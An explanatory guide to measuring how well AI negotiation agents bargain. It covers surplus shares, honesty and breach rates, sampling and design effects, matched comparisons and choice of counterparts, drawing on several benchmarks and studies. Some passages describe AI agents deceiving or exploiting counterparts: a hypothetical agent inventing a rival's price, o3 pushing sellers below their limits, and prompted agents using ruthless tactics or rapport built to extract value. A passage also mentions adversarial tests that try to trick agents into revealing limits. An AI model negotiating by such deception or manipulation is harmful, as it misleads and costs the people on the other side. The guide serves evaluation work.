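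Zhang and colleagues also measured results in money by giving the agents 192 purchasing scenarios with resale values and costs. Claude Opus 4.6 missed 29% of the profit it could have made, the best fixed rule missed 50%, and GPT-4o-mini missed 80%. The weakest agents all had profit margins of around 26% on the deals they closed, even though the share of profit they missed differed by tens of percentage points. A firm that tracked only the margin on completed deals would have overlooked most of that difference.

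Because the testers know the counterpart's formulas, they can calculate how best to bargain with it. Their optimal policy tracks the probability of about 300 possible combinations of limit, urgency and stance, and updates these probabilities after every move. It works backwards from the deadline, finding the best action for every situation in the last round, then using those results to find the best actions in each earlier round. GLM-5.1 secured 76.8% as much surplus as this policy, Claude Opus 4.6 secured 76.3%, and GPT-4o-mini secured 22.2%.

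To find out why the models fell short of the optimal policy, the researchers gave some of them the correct probabilities for the counterpart's traits and, separately, the traits themselves. The probabilities closed only 1% of the gap for Claude Opus 4.7 and made GPT-4o-mini slightly worse. Knowing the traits closed only 2% of GPT-4o-mini's gap, so its main problem was deciding how to use the information. Claude Opus 4.7 did better than the optimal policy once it knew the traits, which is possible because the policy has to infer them.

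All 13 models also secured less surplus when the counterpart's messages reflected its real stance than when they were noncommittal. The loss reached 0.063 for Claude Opus 4.6. Zhang and colleagues think the models conceded too much to friendly messages and reacted badly to pressure.

The optimal policy is optimal only against this simulator. Real sellers don't follow its formulas, so an agent that reaches 76% of the optimum in TERMS-Bench won't necessarily get 76% of what an expert could get from a real seller. The policy also has an advantage over the agents because it receives the counterpart's mood signals directly, while they have to infer them from messages.

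Each model negotiated each scenario only once, at temperature zero, so the results don't show how much an agent varies between repetitions. When the software can't parse a model's reply, it accepts the counterpart's latest offer if that is no worse than walking away. A garbled message can therefore lead to a deal, although the researchers record it as a violation.

The ranking also depends on the scenarios. In the hardest of five difficulty groups, Claude Opus 4.6 fell from first place to fifth and GLM-5.1 from second to ninth.

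### Value for both sides

In a negotiation over price alone, the price only divides a fixed surplus, but when there are several issues to settle, the terms can also change the size of the surplus.

Albayaydh and Zhao use an example with 100 units each of two goods, A and B. One party values each unit of A at 2 points and each unit of B at 1 point, and the other party values them the other way round.

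| Division | First party | Second party | Total | Pareto efficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half of each good to each party | 150 | 150 | 300 | No |
| All of A to the first, all of B to the second | 200 | 200 | 400 | Yes |
| Everything to the first party | 300 | 0 | 300 | Yes |

A division is *Pareto efficient* if no other division would make one party better off without making the other worse off. The even split is not Pareto efficient, because both parties would gain 50 points by swapping the goods they value less. Giving everything to the first party is Pareto efficient, because any change would make that party worse off. So a Pareto-efficient deal can be very unequal, and it doesn't always have a higher total than an inefficient one.

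A tester can measure the value created for both sides as

joint value = both parties' gains added together / the largest total possible

Scoring the total value a deal creates requires both parties' valuations of every issue, in units that can sensibly be added, such as dollars. Testers would rarely have these outside a simulation. An agent can also get a perfect score while gaining nothing for its principal. If a buyer values a desk at $100 and the seller values it at $60, a buyer's agent that pays $100 creates the full $40 of value, but the seller gets all of it.

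Albayaydh and Zhao tried this kind of task on two small Llama models, running each 30 times under each set of rules. In free conversation, the smaller model created 75.3% of the possible value in runs with a recorded agreement, and 67.8% across all runs, with failures counted as zero. The first figure is about what an even split achieves in the basic example, which suggests the agents found few of the available trades.

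When the model had to write its offers in a fixed format, every run ended in agreement and the average rose eight percentage points to 75.8%. Most of that improvement came from fewer recorded failures, since deals in free conversation had been worth almost as much. But two of the failures recorded in free conversation were actually deals. If they were worth as much as the other deals, the average for free conversation would be about 73%, and the improvement would be about three points.

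### Conduct and cost

The *breach rate* covers the principal's instructions:

breach rate = negotiations with at least one breach / all negotiations

To score whether the agent followed its instructions, the principal needs only the instructions and a full log, not the seller's limit. The score should count offers as well as deals. If the buyer's limit is $100, an offer of $105 is a breach even if the seller holds out for more. The instructions may also cover delivery dates, quantities or what the agent can reveal.

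In TERMS-Bench, critical violations include offers beyond the principal's limit, prices outside the permitted range and invalid actions. GLM-5.1 committed at least one violation in 1.33% of its negotiations (24 of 1,800), and Qwen3.6-Plus did so in 2.06%. GPT-4o-mini committed none but secured the least surplus. The violation rate is the same for a $1 overspend as for a $500 one, so testers should also record the size of each overspend.

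Honesty is harder to score. One possible measure is

false-statement rate = negotiations with at least one false statement of fact / all negotiations

To judge whether an agent lied, the tester needs the full conversation and the facts the agent had. If the agent claims that another shop sells the same desk for $70 and no such shop exists, the claim is plainly false. But if an agent whose limit is $100 says "I can't go above $75", some people regard that as ordinary bluffing and others as a lie. Testers have to decide how to score such statements before they read the transcripts, or they may judge an agent they like more leniently.

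An agent can get a perfect honesty score by sending only prices. It can also hurt its principal by being honest, for instance by telling the seller that the buyer would pay up to $100. Zhang and colleagues flag disclosures of a private limit separately from other violations.

Outcomes alone don't show whether an agent reported its valuation truthfully. Albayaydh and Zhao also ran sealed-bid auctions in which the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid, so the best strategy is to bid what the item is worth to you. For both models, the bidder who valued the item most won all 30 auctions. One model's winning bid matched its true value of 90 every time, while the other's did so only once, with bids ranging from 75 to 100. The inaccurate bids did no harm because the next-highest valuation was 65. If a rival had bid 95, a bidder who bid 100 would have paid 5 more than the item was worth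 to it. Most of these bids were close to the true value, and they may reflect poor reasoning more than deceit.

For the counterpart's satisfaction, a tester can ask people how fair the deal was or whether they would deal with the agent again:

satisfaction = sum of the ratings / number of counterparts who answered

An agent can get high ratings from its counterparts by overpaying. Counterparts who left in anger may never submit a rating, so the response rate should be reported with the average rating. Ratings can also fail to reflect real differences in price, as happened in Project Deal. They may still help predict whether a supplier comes back. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment by Herold and colleagues (2025) in which an AI's negotiating style affected suppliers' trust and their willingness to deal again.

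Time and cost can go into a single figure:

net gain = (total gain − total cost) / all negotiations

Costs include model fees, delays and the time employees spend checking deals. If an employee earning $36 an hour takes ten minutes to approve the deal for each desk, the check costs $6, nearly a third of an average gain of $20. Negotiations that end without a deal also have to be counted, because they take time too.

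The number of rounds is a poor measure of quality by itself, since an agent can finish in one round by accepting the first offer. In Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, Gemini 2.5 Flash was the quickest buyer, averaging 5.7 rounds, and had the lowest conditional share (24.3%) and the lowest agreement rate (86.4%). Taking longer didn't guarantee better terms. Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 7.1 rounds and a conditional share of 44.9%, while o3 got 47.2% in 6.5 rounds.

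### Whose benefit counts

Researchers judge negotiators by different outcomes. Zhang and colleagues treat the principal's gain as the agent's goal, and Bergemann and colleagues rank models by the surplus they secure for their own side. Albayaydh and Zhao's main measure is the total value for both sides. Others might judge an agent by how fairly it treats the other side.

Suppose two agents each try to buy 100 desks. The seller will accept no less than $60 per desk, and the buyer will pay no more than $100. Agent A bargains hard and closes 80 deals at $68, while Agent B closes 96 deals at $78.

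| What counts | Agent A | Agent B | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal's total gain | $2,560 | $2,112 | A |
| Joint gain | $3,200 | $3,840 | B |
| Seller's gain per deal (an even split gives $20) | $8 | $18 | B |

If Agent A could close 98 deals at the same $68, it would also lead on joint gain, with $3,920, and Agent B would lead only on the seller's gain. A real model, o3, led on both conditional share and agreement rate in Bergemann and colleagues' tournament, as buyer and as seller.

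The argument for scoring the principal's gain is that the agent works for the principal. An agent that pays $78 when it could have paid $68 gives away $10 of its principal's money, and the seller can refuse a bad offer or use an agent too. But this score doesn't count harm to the other side. On listings where no deal could suit both parties, o3 as buyer went over its limit only 0.1% of the time, but the sellers it faced went below theirs 5% of the time. When the seller was GPT-4.1, the rate was 11.5%. Most of these sales would have looked like successes to o3's principal.

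Joint gain makes more sense for a marketplace that serves both buyers and sellers, or for a company whose divisions trade with each other. In the invented example, Agent A's 20 impasses waste $800 that the two sides could have shared, while the price only moves money from one side to the other. Because the price doesn't change joint gain, the measure is of little use to a buyer, who cares whether the desk costs $61 or $99.

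One reason to score fair treatment is that a counterpart with a weaker agent may not notice its disadvantage, as in Project Deal. Fairness also matters to a buyer who expects to need the same supplier next year. But fairness is hard to score. An even split requires knowing the seller's true limit, and an agent that always offered an even split would be easy to exploit. If the buyer's limit is $100, a seller with a limit of $60 could claim a limit of $80, and the agent would pay $90 instead of $80.

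Rules about conduct avoid that problem because a tester can check them without deciding what the right price was. The tester can check whether an agent lied or, in a simulation, whether it led a seller to accept a loss. Someone choosing an agent can reasonably judge candidates mainly by the principal's gain and still reject one that makes its gains by doing either.

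## Choosing scenarios and the number of repetitions

An agent's average score depends on which negotiations are included. If a tester uses only desk sales in which the buyer's highest price is far above the seller's lowest, the agreement rate will be high, but it will fall when the agent meets sellers with less room to lower their price. The tester therefore has to decide which negotiations the result should describe before running any tests.

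### Defining the population

The *population* is the full set of negotiations that the result is meant to describe. A tester might define it as "used office furniture priced between $50 and $500, bought from dealers in Britain and India over the next year, in English or Hindi, with the dealer usually naming the first price." "Furniture purchases" would be too vague.

A firm with good records can draw past purchases at random and turn each one into a scenario. But purchase records usually leave out the negotiations that failed, so the sample would contain too few difficult sellers. The records also don't include the sellers' limits, so the tester has to make those up and should try several plausible sets to see whether the conclusions change.

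The population of scenarios also includes different ways for the agent to learn what its principal wants. Most simulations give the agent an exact limit, but in real use a person may say only that they'd "like to keep this under a hundred or so."

### Groups and weights

A purely random sample may contain very few of the cases that matter most. Testers therefore divide the population of scenarios into groups (*strata*) and decide how many to run from each. For negotiations, it is useful to group scenarios by the size of the surplus, the number of issues, whether the agent buys or sells, who opens, the language, and whether any deal is possible.

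If the seller always opens, as in Bergemann and colleagues' simulator, a tester can't tell whether sellers do well because they are selling or because they go first. Letting buyers open half the time separates the two effects.

Even if each of the six characteristics has only two values, there are 64 combinations. The tester doesn't need a large sample of every combination, as long as each value appears often enough for the tester to measure its own effect.

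Suppose a firm divides its purchases into three groups and runs 200 scenarios in each:

| Group | Share of real purchases | Scenarios tested | Mean surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price only, surplus under $50 | 70% | 200 | 0.55 |
| Price only, surplus of $50 or more | 15% | 200 | 0.45 |
| Price, delivery and warranty | 15% | 200 | 0.35 |

The plain average over the 600 scenarios is 0.45, but it describes a firm that makes equal numbers of each kind of purchase. To get this firm's average, the tester multiplies each group's result by its share of real purchases:

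0.70 × 0.55 + 0.15 × 0.45 + 0.15 × 0.35 = 0.505

Equal groups make the overall average a little less precise but the results for small groups more precise. If results have a standard deviation of 0.25 within each group, the 95% margin for the overall average is about ±0.026, compared with ±0.020 for a 70/15/15 split of the 600 scenarios. The margin for each small group shrinks from ±0.053 to ±0.035. A tester who cares only about the overall average should give more scenarios to groups that are common or have widely varying results.

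Cases in which no deal is possible need their own group, because they have no surplus to share. A firm can rarely observe how common they are among its own purchases. It's safer to report the false agreement rate separately and then work out the cost under several assumptions. If the agent makes a false agreement in 2% of impossible cases, 10,000 negotiations will produce 20 of them if a tenth are impossible and 60 if three tenths are. (Very rare failures need a sample designed to find them.)

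### When only the language changes

Language is easy to forget when choosing scenarios, because most negotiation tests use only English. *The Language of Bargaining* (Sinha, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) ran 4,320 games between language models in English, Hindi, Punjabi and Gujarati, with the same rules and stakes in every language. It paired four models in all 12 possible orders and ran each pairing 30 times per language in each of three types of game.

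In the ultimatum game, one agent proposes how to divide a pot of 100, and both get nothing if the other agent refuses. In the buy-sell game, a buyer and seller bargain over a price that splits a surplus of 20. In the exchange game, the agents swap two kinds of resources.

| Language | Ultimatum: acceptance rate | Ultimatum: average first offer | Buy-sell: seller's gain out of 20 | Exchange: units traded |
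|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 93.1% | 43.31 | 7.12 | 16.05 |
| Gujarati | 84.4% | 43.20 | 7.93 | 18.77 |
| Hindi | 88.3% | 45.08 | 8.22 | 18.70 |
| Punjabi | 86.7% | 37.96 | 8.17 | 18.59 |

The drop in acceptance was statistically significant for Gujarati and Punjabi, but not for Hindi, after correcting for the number of comparisons. First offers were also lower in Punjabi than in any other language. In the exchange game, the agents traded more in all three Indian languages than in English, but their final payoffs hardly changed.

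The buy-sell game is the closest to the desk negotiations, and in it the split of the surplus did not differ significantly between languages. Language could still affect price, though. Hindi sellers gained 1.10 more than English sellers, and the published spreads imply a 95% interval from about −0.7 to 2.9. As a share of the surplus of 20, that interval runs from a loss of 4 percentage points to a gain of 15.

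The choice of model mattered far more. In English, GPT-4o took nearly the whole surplus as a seller, while GPT-3.5 Turbo took less than 1 out of 20.

Sinha and colleagues wrote the instructions in English and added a line telling the agents to bargain only in the chosen language. The English games had no such line, so the instructions differed slightly as well as the language. To check whether this mattered, they repeated the ultimatum game with three other versions of the line, one written in the target language. Acceptance was again lower in Gujarati and Punjabi, but how often the proposer came out ahead was less stable, ranging from 52% to 71% of games in Punjabi depending on the wording.

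All four models date from 2024 or earlier, so the effects may be larger or smaller in newer ones. Still, a firm whose agent negotiates purchases in Gujarati shouldn't assume that results from a test in English apply to that agent.

The study has 360 runs of each game in each language, which is plenty for an average over these 12 pairings. But every run of a game used the same stakes, so more runs of these very few scenarios wouldn't show whether the effects hold for other stakes.

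### More scenarios or more repetitions

Suppose a tester can run 1,000 negotiations, either by repeating 50 scenarios 20 times each or by running 1,000 scenarios once each. The second plan is much better for estimating the average over a large population of scenarios, because repetitions of one scenario tend to give similar results.

The *within-scenario correlation*, written ρ (rho), measures this similarity. It is the fraction of the total variance (the standard deviation squared) that comes from differences between scenarios. It ranges from 0, where the scenario makes no difference to the result, to 1, where every repetition of a scenario gives the same result and so adds no information.

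With m repetitions of each scenario, the variance of the average is larger than it would be for independent negotiations by a factor called the *design effect*:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

For 20 repetitions and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.5, or 10.5. The 1,000 negotiations therefore carry as much information as about 95 independent ones (1,000/10.5).

The formula follows from adding up two sources of error. With a standard deviation of 0.25, the total variance is 0.0625. At ρ = 0.5, half of that (0.03125) comes from differences between scenarios and half from differences between repetitions. Averaging over 50 scenarios divides the first half by 50, and averaging over 1,000 runs divides the second half by 1,000:

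0.03125/50 + 0.03125/1,000 = 0.000656

The standard error is the square root of that sum, about 0.026. Treating all 1,000 results as independent would understate it as 0.008. More repetitions can shrink only the second term, which is already tiny. Even with unlimited repetitions, 50 scenarios would give no more precision than 50/0.5, or 100, independent negotiations.

These are some ways of dividing the same 1,000 negotiations, again with ρ = 0.5 and a standard deviation of 0.25:

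| Scenarios | Repetitions | Design effect | Equivalent independent negotiations | 95% margin for the mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 20 | 10.5 | 95 | ±0.051 |
| 100 | 10 | 5.5 | 182 | ±0.037 |
| 200 | 5 | 3 | 333 | ±0.027 |
| 500 | 2 | 1.5 | 667 | ±0.019 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1 | 1,000 | ±0.016 |

New scenarios cost money to write and check, which can justify some repetition. For a fixed budget, the most efficient number of repetitions is

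m = √[(cost of a new scenario / cost of a run) × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a scenario costs $9 to prepare and each run costs $1, it is best at ρ = 0.5 to run each scenario three times. If a program generates scenarios for almost nothing, it is best to run each one once.

### When repetitions are still needed

Measures of consistency such as pass^k still need repetitions of the same scenario, and so does any estimate of ρ itself.

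To measure both the average and the consistency with 1,000 negotiations, the tester could run 600 scenarios once, then choose 40 of them at random and run those ten more times each. The first 600 runs give the average, with a margin of about ±0.020, and the repeated runs show how much the agent's results vary on the same scenario. The tester shouldn't average all 1,000 results together, because each repeated scenario would then count eleven times as much as each of the others.

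Repetitions are also useful when the scenarios are the whole population. If a firm has exactly 50 standing contracts and only wants to know how the agent will do on those, differences between contracts no longer add sampling error. Only the second term in the calculation above remains, and 20 repetitions of each contract give a margin of about ±0.011. The same data would give a margin of about ±0.051 if the firm wanted to generalize to other contracts.

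### The margin in a freight study

Freight brokers hire carriers to move loads and try to pay them as little as possible. *Anchor-and-Resume Concession Under Dynamic Pricing for LLM-Augmented Freight Negotiation* (Nguyen, Wang and Bras, 2026) simulated 115,125 such negotiations. In most of them, a formula set the broker's offers and no language model was involved.

In each negotiation, the broker had up to ten rounds to agree on a rate between a floor and a ceiling. Partway through, a simulated pricing system moved the broker's target by 5% to 40%. The researchers designed a formula to adapt to the new target without taking back an offer. It concedes quickly when the gap between the floor and the target is narrow and slowly when it is wide. They compared it with three fixed schedules and a tit-for-tat rule that mostly copies the carrier's concessions. Each strategy faced five kinds of programmed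 carrier at 12 price spreads, with 350 loads for every combination, or 21,000 negotiations in all.

The last column of this table multiplies the two before it:

| Broker's strategy | Agreement rate | Conditional surplus share | Surplus share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow fixed schedule | 66.0% | 0.722 | 0.477 |
| Steady fixed schedule | 68.4% | 0.691 | 0.473 |
| Fast fixed schedule | 72.3% | 0.636 | 0.460 |
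| Tit-for-tat | 66.5% | 0.695 | 0.462 |
| Adaptive formula | 65.1% | 0.690 | 0.449 |

The adaptive formula never took back an offer, while the fast schedule did so about once in every four negotiations. But the adaptive formula secured the smallest share of the surplus, which is easy to miss because the paper reports agreement and savings separately.

Nguyen and colleagues give a 95% margin of ±0.7 percentage points for the agreement rates. The standard formula for 21,000 independent trials, at the rate that makes the margin widest (50%), gives the same figure:

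1.96 × √(0.5 × 0.5 / 21,000) = 0.0068

So the margin treats all 21,000 negotiations as independent. But they are related, because their outcomes depend on the carrier type. The adaptive formula closed 100% of deals with two of the five types, 25.2% with carriers that open high and then barely move, and 4.6% with hardliners. The overall average implies about 96% for the fifth type.

Whether this makes the margin too narrow depends on the claim. If the claim is about a market with exactly these five carriers in equal numbers, the margin is too wide, because the differences between carriers are part of the design and only the variation within each type adds uncertainty. The margin would be about ±0.3 points if the loads were otherwise unrelated.

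The study has only five examples from which to generalize about carriers. Their agreement rates have a standard deviation of about 46 points, so the standard error of their average is 46/√5, or about 21 points. With so few examples, a 95% interval extends 2.8 standard errors each way, or about ±58 points, and adding loads would barely narrow it. The interval is only a rough guide, because the researchers picked the five types to cover a range of styles instead of sampling them from real carriers.

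The mix of carriers can also change the ranking. With equal numbers of each type, tit-for-tat closes slightly more deals than the adaptive formula. If carriers that open high made up 30% of the market and hardliners only 10%, the adaptive formula would close 67.2% of deals and tit-for-tat 64.6%. A broker can reweight the published results to match its own mix of carriers.

The study's smaller experiments with language models include true repetitions. In one, a language model acted as the broker in 225 cases, ten times each, and closed 69.6% of the deals. The stated margin of ±1.9 points again comes from the formula for independent trials, here 2,250 of them. If the correlation between outcomes within a case were 0.5, the design effect would be 5.5 and the margin about ±4.5 points.

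In another experiment, language models played the carriers, and the adaptive formula closed 75.8% of deals over 30 repetitions of each case, up from 64.4% against the programmed carriers. Assuming the same correlation widens the margin from ±1.0 to about ±4.0 points. The 11.4-point increase would still be about three standard errors, so it is probably real.

### Comparing two agents on the same scenarios

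If one agent gets easy sellers and the other gets tough ones, the difference in their results is partly due to the sellers. This evens out with enough scenarios, but a tester can remove much of the problem by giving both agents the same scenarios, as TERMS-Bench did.

The tester should also use the same *random seeds* for both agents. A seed is the number that starts a program's sequence of random choices, so a simulated seller with the same seed begins with the same hidden limit and patience. The conversations still diverge once the agents make different offers, and the simulator's seed doesn't control the randomness in the agents' own models.

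With n scenarios per agent, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

√[(s_A² + s_B² − 2r × s_A × s_B) / n]

where s_A and s_B are the agents' standard deviations and r is the correlation between their results on the same scenario. Suppose each agent runs 400 scenarios, each standard deviation is 0.25, and one agent's average surplus share is 0.03 higher.

| Design | Correlation between agents | Standard error of the difference | 95% interval for the difference |
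|---|---|---|---|
| Separate scenarios | 0 | 0.018 | −0.005 to 0.065 |
| Same scenarios and seeds | 0.8 | 0.008 | 0.014 to 0.046 |

Only the matched design shows that the first agent is better. With separate scenarios for each agent, the tester would need 2,000 per agent instead of 400 to get the same precision. The correlation of 0.8 between the agents' scores is an assumption, and matching reduces the number of scenarios by less if the agents do poorly on different ones.

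The analysis also has to use the matching, so the tester subtracts one agent's score from the other's on each scenario and calculates the standard error from those differences. Nguyen and colleagues gave every strategy the same price changes but used statistical tests meant for independent samples, so their data could probably have supported more precise comparisons.

Project Deal shows how much an unmatched comparison can mislead. Opus agents sold goods for an average of $24.18 to buyers with Haiku agents and $18.63 to buyers with Opus agents, a gap of $5.55. But the two groups of deals may have involved different goods. When Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets, an Opus buyer saved only $2.45. Anthropic also calculated its standard errors by person, because one person's purchases and sales are related in the same way as repetitions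 of a scenario.

### How many scenarios a five-point difference takes

Suppose one agent closes 80% of the possible deals and the tester wants to be able to detect a rival that closes 85%. The tester has to choose two risks. The usual choices are a 5% chance of declaring a difference when there is none and an 80% chance of detecting a real five-point difference (the test's *power*). These correspond to 1.96 and 0.84 standard errors. With separate scenarios and one run of each, the number needed per agent is

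n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.80 × 0.20 + 0.85 × 0.15) / 0.05² ≈ 900

The number of scenarios needed depends on the rates being compared. Telling 50% from 55% takes about 1,560 scenarios per agent, while telling 90% from 95% takes about 430. Smaller differences require many more scenarios, with about 24,600 per agent needed to tell 80% from 81%.

Repeating scenarios multiplies the total number of negotiations needed by the design effect. With five repetitions of each scenario and a correlation of 0.5, each agent needs about 2,700 negotiations, spread over 540 scenarios. With 20 repetitions, it needs about 9,500 negotiations, but the number of scenarios falls only to about 470.

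Matching reduces the total instead. If both agents face the same scenarios, the cases in which both close the deal or both fail don't help to separate them. With q as the fraction of scenarios in which only one agent closes, the number of scenarios is approximately

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (q − 0.05²) / 0.05²

If only the new agent closes a deal in 10% of the scenarios and only the old agent does in 5%, then q is 0.15 and the tester needs about 460 scenarios. If the agents' results were unrelated, q would be 0.29 and the formula would give 900 again.

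These numbers apply to one overall comparison. A firm that wants to detect a five-point difference separately in Hindi and in English needs a full sample in each language.

### Project Swap

Anthropic's *Project Swap* (2026), a more controlled sequel to Project Deal, combined matched comparisons with many repetitions. Employees in six offices each brought in a book to give away and chatted briefly with Claude about what they liked to read. Claude-powered agents then pitched the books and haggled with one another on an open trading floor. The aim was for everyone to get a book they'd enjoy.

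Each participant also ranked ten books, so the researchers could check how well the agent understood that person's taste. They compared the agent's and the person's preferences for each of the 45 possible pairs of books. After a five-minute chat, the two agreed on 61% of the pairs. A random ranking would agree on 50% on average, so the agent matched the person on only about five more pairs than chance, though Anthropic calls the result surprisingly good for such a short conversation.

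The agents traded well given what they knew. Participants missed out on better books mostly because their agents knew too little about the participants' preferences, and less because of bad trading. A test that gave every agent its principal's exact preferences would have missed the main problem. If an agent will get its instructions from a short chat in real use, the test scenarios should start with such a chat.

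Anthropic then re-ran every trading floor dozens of times with different models and instructions. The choice of model affected the negotiating results more than the instructions did. This is consistent with the earlier Project Deal, where telling agents to bargain aggressively had no significant effect.

Re-running the same floor is a good way to compare models because the people, their tastes and their books don't change. But the claim that the model matters more than the instructions depends on which models and instructions are compared. A large model and a small one may differ greatly, while two sets of instructions may differ only in tone. Leaving the principal's spending limit out of the instructions would probably matter a great deal.

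The agents' results within one run are also linked, because only one of them can end up with a particular book. Fifty agents on one trading floor therefore don't provide fifty independent results, and it is safest to count the whole floor as one. Dozens of re-runs can measure very precisely how a change of model affects these employees and their books. Anthropic would need new participants and new trading floors to find out whether the change has the same effect on other people.

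## Choosing the counterparts

In the freight simulations, the broker's best strategy depended on how many carriers of each type it faced. An agent's share of the surplus depends on its counterpart's behaviour as well as its own. A single score for an agent is therefore an average over some set of counterparts, and a different set could put another agent first.

### A hard bargainer and a soft one

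Suppose every agent is either hard or soft. A hard agent demands 70% of the surplus and never moves. A soft agent aims for an even split but will take 30% if it has to. These are the surplus shares each one gets:

| Agent | Against a soft counterpart | Against a hard counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.7 | 0 |
| Soft | 0.5 | 0.3 |

If a fraction p of the counterparts are soft, the averages are

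hard agent = 0.7p

soft agent = 0.5p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.3 + 0.2p

| Soft counterparts in the field | Hard agent's average | Soft agent's average |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0.56 | 0.46 |
| 60% | 0.42 | 0.42 |
| 20% | 0.14 | 0.34 |

Each agent behaves the same way in all three rows, but the hard agent leads when most counterparts are soft and falls behind the soft one when most are hard. The order flips at 60%. Looking only at completed deals would hide this change, because the hard agent's conditional surplus share is 0.70 in every row.

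### Separating the negotiator from the partner

Psychologists have had the same problem with people. Elfenbein (2021), in *Individual differences in negotiation*, points out that personal traits have predicted negotiation results less well than most people would expect, and argues that theories need to consider the pair. The *social relations model* does this by dividing each score into parts:

score of i against j = overall average + negotiator effect of i + partner effect of j + pairing effect of i with j + chance

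The negotiator effect is how much better or worse than average a person does across all counterparts. The partner effect is how much counterparts tend to get from that person. The pairing effect is what remains after accounting for these two, since a person may be unusually well or badly suited to a particular counterpart, as *On the relative importance of individual-level characteristics and dyadic interaction effects*, by Elfenbein, Eisenkraft and colleagues, points out.

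In a field with equal numbers of hard and soft agents, the overall average is 0.375. Hard agents average 0.35 and soft ones 0.40, so the negotiator effects are −0.025 and +0.025. Agents average 0.60 against a soft partner and 0.15 against a hard one, so the partner effects are +0.225 and −0.225. The pairing effects are +0.125 when a hard agent meets a soft one and −0.125 when two of the same type meet. Squaring and averaging these effects gives each one's share of the variation, which is 76% for the partner, 23% for the pairing and 1% for the negotiator.

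Estimating these effects requires each person to negotiate with several partners. *Are Some Negotiators Better than Others?* (Elfenbein, Curhan and colleagues, 2008) used a *round-robin* design, in which everyone in a group meets everyone else. Program on Negotiation's *In Negotiation, How Much Do Personality and Other Individual Differences Matter?* describes how nearly 150 MBA students, in groups of four or five, bargained in pairs over things like a merger or a car, with a different exercise for each partner. About 46% of the variation in scores came from consistent differences between individuals.

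Some people are better negotiators than others, but more than half of the variation came from elsewhere, including the pairing, the exercise and luck. The design can't fully separate those three, because when two students meet only once, in one exercise, an unusual result could come from the match between them or from chance. Testers of AI agents can tell these apart by having the same two agents repeat the same scenario many times, with their memory cleared between runs.

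### Who can sit on the other side

A tester can use a program with fixed rules as the counterpart, as TERMS-Bench does. Every agent then faces the same opposition, and the test can be repeated years later. But an agent or its developer could learn the rules and exploit them in ways that wouldn't work on other counterparts. Fixed rules can also be too rigid. In the freight study, the same broker formula closed more deals when language models played the carriers than when the carriers followed fixed rules.

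Language models make more flexible counterparts, but they may share the same habits. *LLM Rationalis?* compared four of them with human negotiators. The people adapted to the situation and worked out what the other side wanted. The models tended to open at the edge of the range where a deal was possible and aim for fixed points regardless of who had more bargaining power. An agent that does well against such counterparts might do badly against a supplier who adapts. Model providers also update and withdraw their models, which makes the test hard to repeat.

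Using a copy of the agent as its own counterpart costs little, but it can't show whether the agent gets good terms. The buyer's and seller's shares add up to 1 in every deal, so the average over both roles is half the agreement rate. An agent that reaches a deal in 90% of its negotiations with itself scores 0.45, however well it bargains. Self-play can still show whether one role has an advantage. For example, the seller had the advantage when o3 bargained with itself.

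If the agent will negotiate with people, the tester needs some human counterparts. In *Strategic tradeoffs between humans and AI in multi-agent bargaining*, Qian, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had humans, language models and custom statistical programs play the same bargaining games. The programs secured the most surplus by making aggressive proposals, which the other players often rejected. The 216 people and the models earned similar total surplus within their own groups, but the models traded more conservatively. Similar totals therefore don't show that a model can stand in for a person. Human trials are expensive, so samples are usually small, and volunteers playing for small stakes may bargain differently from a supplier whose income depends on the deal.

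Some counterparts should be hostile, such as ones that lie about rival offers or try to trick the agent into revealing its limit. These tests are designed to expose weaknesses, so their results shouldn't go into an average meant to describe ordinary trade. Passing them shows only that the agent resisted the tricks the testers thought of, and real counterparts may learn its habits over time.

A round-robin tournament gives every agent the same set of opponents and shows how each pairing went. But the winner may not be the best negotiator in general, because each agent's score depends on which other agents entered.

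### The MIT competition

Researchers at MIT held a very large tournament of this type. Walsh reports in *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that it took place online in February 2025 and drew entrants from more than 40 countries. Each of the 278 entrants wrote a *prompt*, plain-language instructions for an AI agent. Every agent ran on the same small model, GPT-4o-mini, at a temperature of 0.2, so differences in skill came from the prompts.

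In the preliminary round, 254 agents negotiated over a used table. The final had 197 agents and three exercises: the price of a used chair, an employment contract and a rental contract. In each exercise, every agent met every other agent twice, once in each role. This made 64,262 negotiations in the preliminary round and 38,612 (197 × 196) per exercise in the final, for a total of 180,098.

The organisers scored four outcomes separately:

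- value claimed, which was the agent's own gain in dollars or points
- value created, which was both sides' points added together (contracts only)
- the counterpart's rating of the result, the process and the relationship
- the number of messages

An impasse was worth nothing in the price exercises and 500 of a possible 3,500 points in the contract exercises. The ratings came from AI agents. In a separate check of 228 cases, AI ratings correlated at 0.58 with those of the people who had negotiated, so they were a reasonable but rough substitute.

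Another model, GPT-4.5, rated how much each prompt emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness), both from 0 to 100. One of the researchers rated a fifth of the prompts by hand and mostly agreed with it. The organisers then estimated how results varied with these ratings. The table shows the difference in an agent's own gain that went with 50 extra points of warmth:

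| Exercise | Deals reached | Average gain | Change, all negotiations | Change, completed deals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table | 75% | $37 | +$6 | −$6 |
| Chair | 68% | $28 | +$3 | −$1 (not significant) |
| Employment contract | 69% | 1,634 points | +112 points | −33 points |
| Rental contract | 63% | 1,900 points | +226 points | −90 points |

Warm agents got slightly worse terms in the deals they closed, but they closed more deals and came out ahead.

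The evidence on dominance is more mixed. Agents with 50 more points of dominance gained $3 more per chair negotiation, but dominance had no significant effect on overall gains in the other three exercises. In completed deals, dominant agents got significantly better terms only for the chair and the employment contract.

MIT Sloan's *Even AI won't tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) describes an agent called "The Art of the Deal", whose prompt told it to use ruthless tactics and ignore fairness. Other agents routinely walked away, leaving it with so many impasses that it did poorly even on value claimed, the one thing it was supposed to maximise. Another agent, "Therapist 2.0", was told to build rapport above all else and then use what it learned to get as much as possible out of the deal. It did well on all the measures except perhaps speed, which the article doesn't mention.

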